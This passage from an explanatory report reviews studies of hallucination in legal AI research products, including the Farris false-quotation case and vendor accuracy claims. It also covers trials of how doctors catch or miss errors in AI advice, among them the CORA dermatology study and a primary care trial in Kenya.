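Other errors are harder to catch, even with a citator, a service that warns lawyers when a later court has overruled a case. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard as current abortion law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and LexisNexis's citator marked it with a positive symbol. But the answer was out of date because it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

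Westlaw's citator may have made some errors harder to find. Several times, Westlaw's AI tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the statement first, then added citations and left out any case the citator had red-flagged. If so, readers had no link to the source for the statements most likely to be wrong.

### Cases read backwards

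The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and judge what had probably gone wrong. But the researchers could not see which extracts the model had received, so the causes are less certain than the errors. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause, as a share of each product's hallucinations | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
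|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made an error of fact or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted a false assumption | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents but misread them. One of its answers stated that the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that when a lender takes over the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as returning part of the money. The Court had held the opposite. Another answer stated that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, but the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. A third stated that the Supreme Court of Nebraska had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court has no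 power to do.

Lexis+ AI made mistakes of this kind too. It described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which Missouri's highest court had struck it down. Someone who skimmed that judgment could find the law's text there and think the citation supported the answer.

The products did best on the questions that contained a false assumption, although LLRX lists agreement with a mistaken user among the most dangerous patterns in legal AI and cites this study. When asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI explained that only intentional action can, and cited decisions that supported this. But there were only 22 such questions, and Practical Law mostly avoided the problem by declining to answer.

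### What the companies promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive claimed in early 2024 that retrieval had cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had promised that its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts.

Whether such claims are true depends on what counts as a hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another included any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis's promise covered only the links, and the Wilgarten answer arguably keeps it. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision on school segregation, would keep it too. LexisNexis may not always have kept even this narrow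 promise, since one reviewer reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

Both companies disputed the study's findings, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters said its internal tests found a lower rate. That may well be true if its test questions were closer to what customers ask, but outsiders cannot check because the company has not published the data.

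Thomson Reuters had a better objection, that the study's first version covered Practical Law but not Westlaw's main research tool. The company was largely responsible for that gap because it had turned down three requests for access. It granted access after the first results came out, and when tested, the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two products.

LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon after the tests and made a more careful claim: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

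### Law students with and without AI

A product's errors matter less if its users remove them, so it also helps to measure the finished work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which upper-level law students did legal tasks with a retrieval product (the 2024 version of Vincent AI), with a reasoning model (OpenAI's o1-preview) or without AI. Clio, which now owns Vincent, gives the number of students as 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*

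The six tasks included writing a legal memo, drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, each student did two tasks with each tool and two with neither, assigned at random. This design separates the effect of the tools from differences between students.

Vincent and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis, and those who used Vincent introduced no more hallucinations than students without AI.

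The summary of an earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported some hallucinations in work done with o1-preview, and about as many in work done with Vincent as in work done without AI. vLex, which owned Vincent at the time, went further than that summary in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), announcing that Vincent hallucinated less than the students did.

The trial also can't show that retrieval made the difference, because Vincent and o1-preview ran on different models. The students may have corrected some of Vincent's errors before handing in their work, or accepted more of o1-preview's because it gave them fewer sources to check. Still, the trial is stronger evidence that people can use a retrieval tool without filling their work with false citations than a test of the product alone would be. The researchers also looked for the same errors in work done without AI, a baseline that most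 studies lack. Schwarcz and colleagues took no money from OpenAI or vLex, though both companies gave the students free access.

### False quotations from real cases

In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit dealt with a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, by then Westlaw's AI assistant. John Farris had pleaded guilty and was appealing a sentence lengthened because of his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had filed two briefs, and the judges became suspicious because the main one had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results".

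The judges found three quotations in the brief that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief attributed one to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and two to earlier decisions of the same court. It said the court had held in *United States v. Washington* that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". The judges could not find that sentence or anything much like it in any relevant authority, although it sounds like something a judge would write.

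The brief also misstated what the two decisions held. It claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence of this kind in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did set aside such a sentence, but because of how the lower court had counted the people involved. The brief claimed there was no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had admitted doing so.

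The lawyer explained that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours but did not adequately check its authorities. He accepted that AI had produced the three quotations. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and sent the opinion to its chief judge to consider discipline. It also ordered new briefs from another lawyer, which delayed Farris's appeal.

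The Sixth Circuit held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. He had misstated what genuine cases decided, a kind of error that the study by Magesh and colleagues had found two years earlier. The court cited that study as a warning that tools from trusted legal publishers can be wrong.

The opinion does not establish how the errors arose. CoCounsel may have retrieved the two decisions and misread them, or written the passages without retrieving either one. A simple program that searched each cited source for the quoted words would have caught all three false quotations, but not the misstated holdings, which someone could find only by reading the cases.

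### The products on sale now

Neither a single case nor the 2024 figures can establish an error rate for the current products. The figures predate both the current CoCounsel and Protégé, the assistant that LexisNexis introduced in January 2025. The products may have improved a great deal since then, but a newer model does not guarantee improvement. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

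Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is the largest recent test of legal research products, but it left out the market leaders. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested ChatGPT with web search and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied the 200 questions, which were typical of private practice. Lawyers experienced in research answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored all the answers without knowing their source.

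ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the legal products between 78% and 81%. On the overall score, which also covered the quality of sources and presentation, the four AI products received between 74% and 78% and the lawyers 69%. The legal products' clearest advantage was in citing valid and relevant sources, where they scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average. ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information.

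Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall. The test may have made searching easier than it is in practice, because each question came with an instruction about which jurisdiction to search.

These scores are not hallucination rates. The graders gave partial credit, so a score of 80% could mean many slightly flawed answers or a few useless ones, and LLRX's conclusion that about one answer in five contained errors does not follow. A short, correct answer could also lose points for leaving out something in the reference answer, and Vals AI thinks this lowered the lawyers' scores.

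Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication and has a commercial relationship with at least one vendor that did not withdraw. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors withdraw mainly when they do badly, the published scores will overstate how well legal products perform as a group.

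LexisNexis and Westlaw also sell tools that compare the law of all 50 states, a task the products tested by Vals struggled with. Westlaw advertises "comprehensive reports" from a single search, and LexisNexis promises to do weeks of work in minutes, but *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that the companies publish few technical details. A test of these 50-state comparisons would cover only part of what the AI research assistants do.

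Reports from users show that AI legal research tools still make false statements about the law. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking the Westlaw and Lexis assistants whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. An answer might cite a case for a rule that the case did not contain. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

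Court records cannot supply the missing rate either, because the number of recorded cases depends on how many people use AI and how often a judge or opponent notices a mistake. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* had reached 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* adds that most reported incidents involved consumer chatbots. This could be because legal products are more reliable, or only because people who represent themselves in court rarely subscribe to them.

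LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters now sell general research assistants, but none of these sources measures how often those assistants state something false or cite a case that does not support their answer. The companies could make such a test much easier. When Magesh and colleagues did their study, LexisNexis's terms of use prohibited automated queries, so the researchers had to paste in every question by hand.

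## Do professionals using these systems catch their errors?

Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect professionals to review every output and take responsibility for it. The lawyer in *Farris* did not check his draft adequately, but one case can't show how often such checks fail. Experiments with doctors give a better idea. Doctors can accept wrong advice too readily, which researchers call automation bias when the advice comes from a machine, and they can also reject or overlook correct advice.

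### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers usually measure automation bias by deliberately putting errors into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

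Half of the physicians received recommendations that contained errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An experiment with 223 health professionals, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it can be, because wrong AI advice made them much less accurate than they were without advice.

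Experience only partly protects professionals from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. People may defer to confident advice whether or not it comes from a machine. In an experiment cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI, and wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

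A low reported rate of automation bias does not necessarily mean that professionals catch most AI errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right, so the figure does not show how often experts accepted wrong advice. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times, and more than half of those switches were mistakes. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

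Doctors also miss errors when their only task is to review a draft. Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates.

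### Both failures in one experiment

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries with a retrieval assistant called CORA. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, repeats the search if the evidence seems insufficient, and answers with citations. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run itself. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

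Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply the following breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The doctors caught about a third of CORA's errors, ending with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where it was wrong. The physicians who reviewed draft messages caught a similar share. In nearly half of the 92, the doctor had not known the answer either and had little basis for spotting the mistake.

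CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the doctors who used it. Most of that gap comes from the 61 decisions in which a doctor kept a wrong answer even though CORA had the right one. Doctors gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one only 17 times, but these errors are more serious because the tool caused them. A doctor who ignores good advice does no worse than without the tool.

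The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. It also drew its questions only from the 45.5% of the original set for which the search had found enough evidence. CORA would probably make more errors on the rest.

### Do citations raise trust whatever their quality?

Doctors' reactions to CORA depended strongly on how they had judged its citations:

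| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues conclude that a passage on the right subject can make a wrong answer look well supported and may be more dangerous than no citation. The second row supports this, but it is based on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated a passage as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

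Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported more trust in a model's answers when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. The participants were not experts, and reporting more trust doesn't necessarily mean they would have made different decisions. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment with doctors, deliberately attaching bad citations to a model's answers.

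The CORA study also made checking unusually easy. The passages appeared on the screen with the relevant sentences highlighted, and the doctors had to judge each one before they could continue. In ordinary use a doctor has to decide to open a link, and none of these experiments recorded how often that happens. Doctors probably do it less often than developers would hope, because people check less when checking takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The CORA study also hid the names of the sources, so it did not measure any extra trust that a well-known guideline might inspire.

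### Good advice left out

NOHARM, the benchmark on which clinical search products made the fewest severe errors, also includes a randomised study of 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of three conditions, for a total of 606 plans:

- With conventional resources, they could search the internet and use reference works but not AI tools.
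- With AI assistance, they could chat with GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the researchers' tests at the time.
- With any resource, they could use whatever they liked, including chatbots and clinical search products.

The physicians took the conditions in varying order, and the benchmark's automatic grader scored their plans against the same lists of actions it used for the AI systems' answers. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the conventional one (adjusted P < 0.05). Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone.

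Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the assistant any messages, and they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. Plans written with AI were better than those written without it, and this gap was larger than the difference between the assigned conditions. But physicians chose whether to use the assistant, so differences in their skill or in the cases could explain part of the larger gap. Longer conversations were not associated with better plans.

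In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out. If physicians had added everything it suggested, good or bad, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own advice in those chats. The physicians had evidently thought of useful actions that the model missed.

Leaving out a suggestion is not always a misjudgement, because a physician may have thought it too obvious to write down or not part of such a plan. The benchmark's strict grader could still count it as missing. The study also included no planted errors, so it is better evidence that physicians neglect good advice than of how well they catch bad advice.

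The study also provides little evidence about retrieval products. The AI-assisted condition tested a general chat model. In the third condition, physicians could use clinical search products, but they chose their own tools and could combine several. Wu and colleagues compared those tools only after the fact, and found that some were associated with higher scores and others were not.

Earlier trials of doctors using AI had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved decisions about patients' care but took more time. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its output before or after making their own assessment, though the pairing was not clearly better than AI alone. A review of 52 clinical studies, quoted by Medical Economics, also found that physicians working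 with AI did not outperform medical AI alone. Medical Economics attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

Wu and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as systems improve, but they did not measure this. One likely reason is that a run of good answers builds trust. In the mammography study, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible before it gave wrong ones.

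Another reason is that a doctor who disagrees with a very accurate system is usually the one who is wrong. Suppose the doctor is right with probability h and the system with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the doctor is

$$\frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a) + a(1-h)}$$

With h at 0.71 and a at 0.875, roughly the figures in the CORA study, the doctor would be right in 26% of disagreements. (The actual share was 48 of 219, or 22%.) If the system's accuracy rose to 98%, the share would fall to 5%. A doctor who always kept their own answer would then be wrong in 19 of 20 disagreements, and would soon learn to defer. But a doctor who always deferred would catch none of the system's errors. To find the one disagreement in twenty where the system is wrong, the doctor needs evidence about the particular case, such as a passage that contradicts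 the answer, because the track record always favours the system.

People's sense of how much AI has influenced them does not seem to help them notice its errors. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, using AI made 65 more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than did students whose accuracy had not changed.

### What happens to patients

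The results so far are scores for answers, drafts or written plans. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, provides evidence about patients from a randomised trial at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the care there. The researchers assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o. It reads the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

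The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

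Written records improved more clearly. Reviewers of 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult, with odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71. But clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved without any change in care. The trial found no clear difference in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits at the same group of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), physicians' ratings showed fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with a nearly identical tool. Better ratings of this kind evidently do not guarantee a measurable change in patient outcomes.

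The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to warnings. Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and partly followed it in 57.3%. The reviewers considered 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Only 42 alerts contained advice they rated unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so most of the unjustified responses were probably failures to act fully on sound advice.

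*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs of automation bias. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but the notes would look the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

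Neither trial tested a retrieval product such as OpenEvidence. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak in July 2026 that there was not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Such evidence will be expensive to collect because the worst outcomes are rare in primary care. In the Kenya trial, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or were hospitalized. Simulations based on that trial suggest that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.
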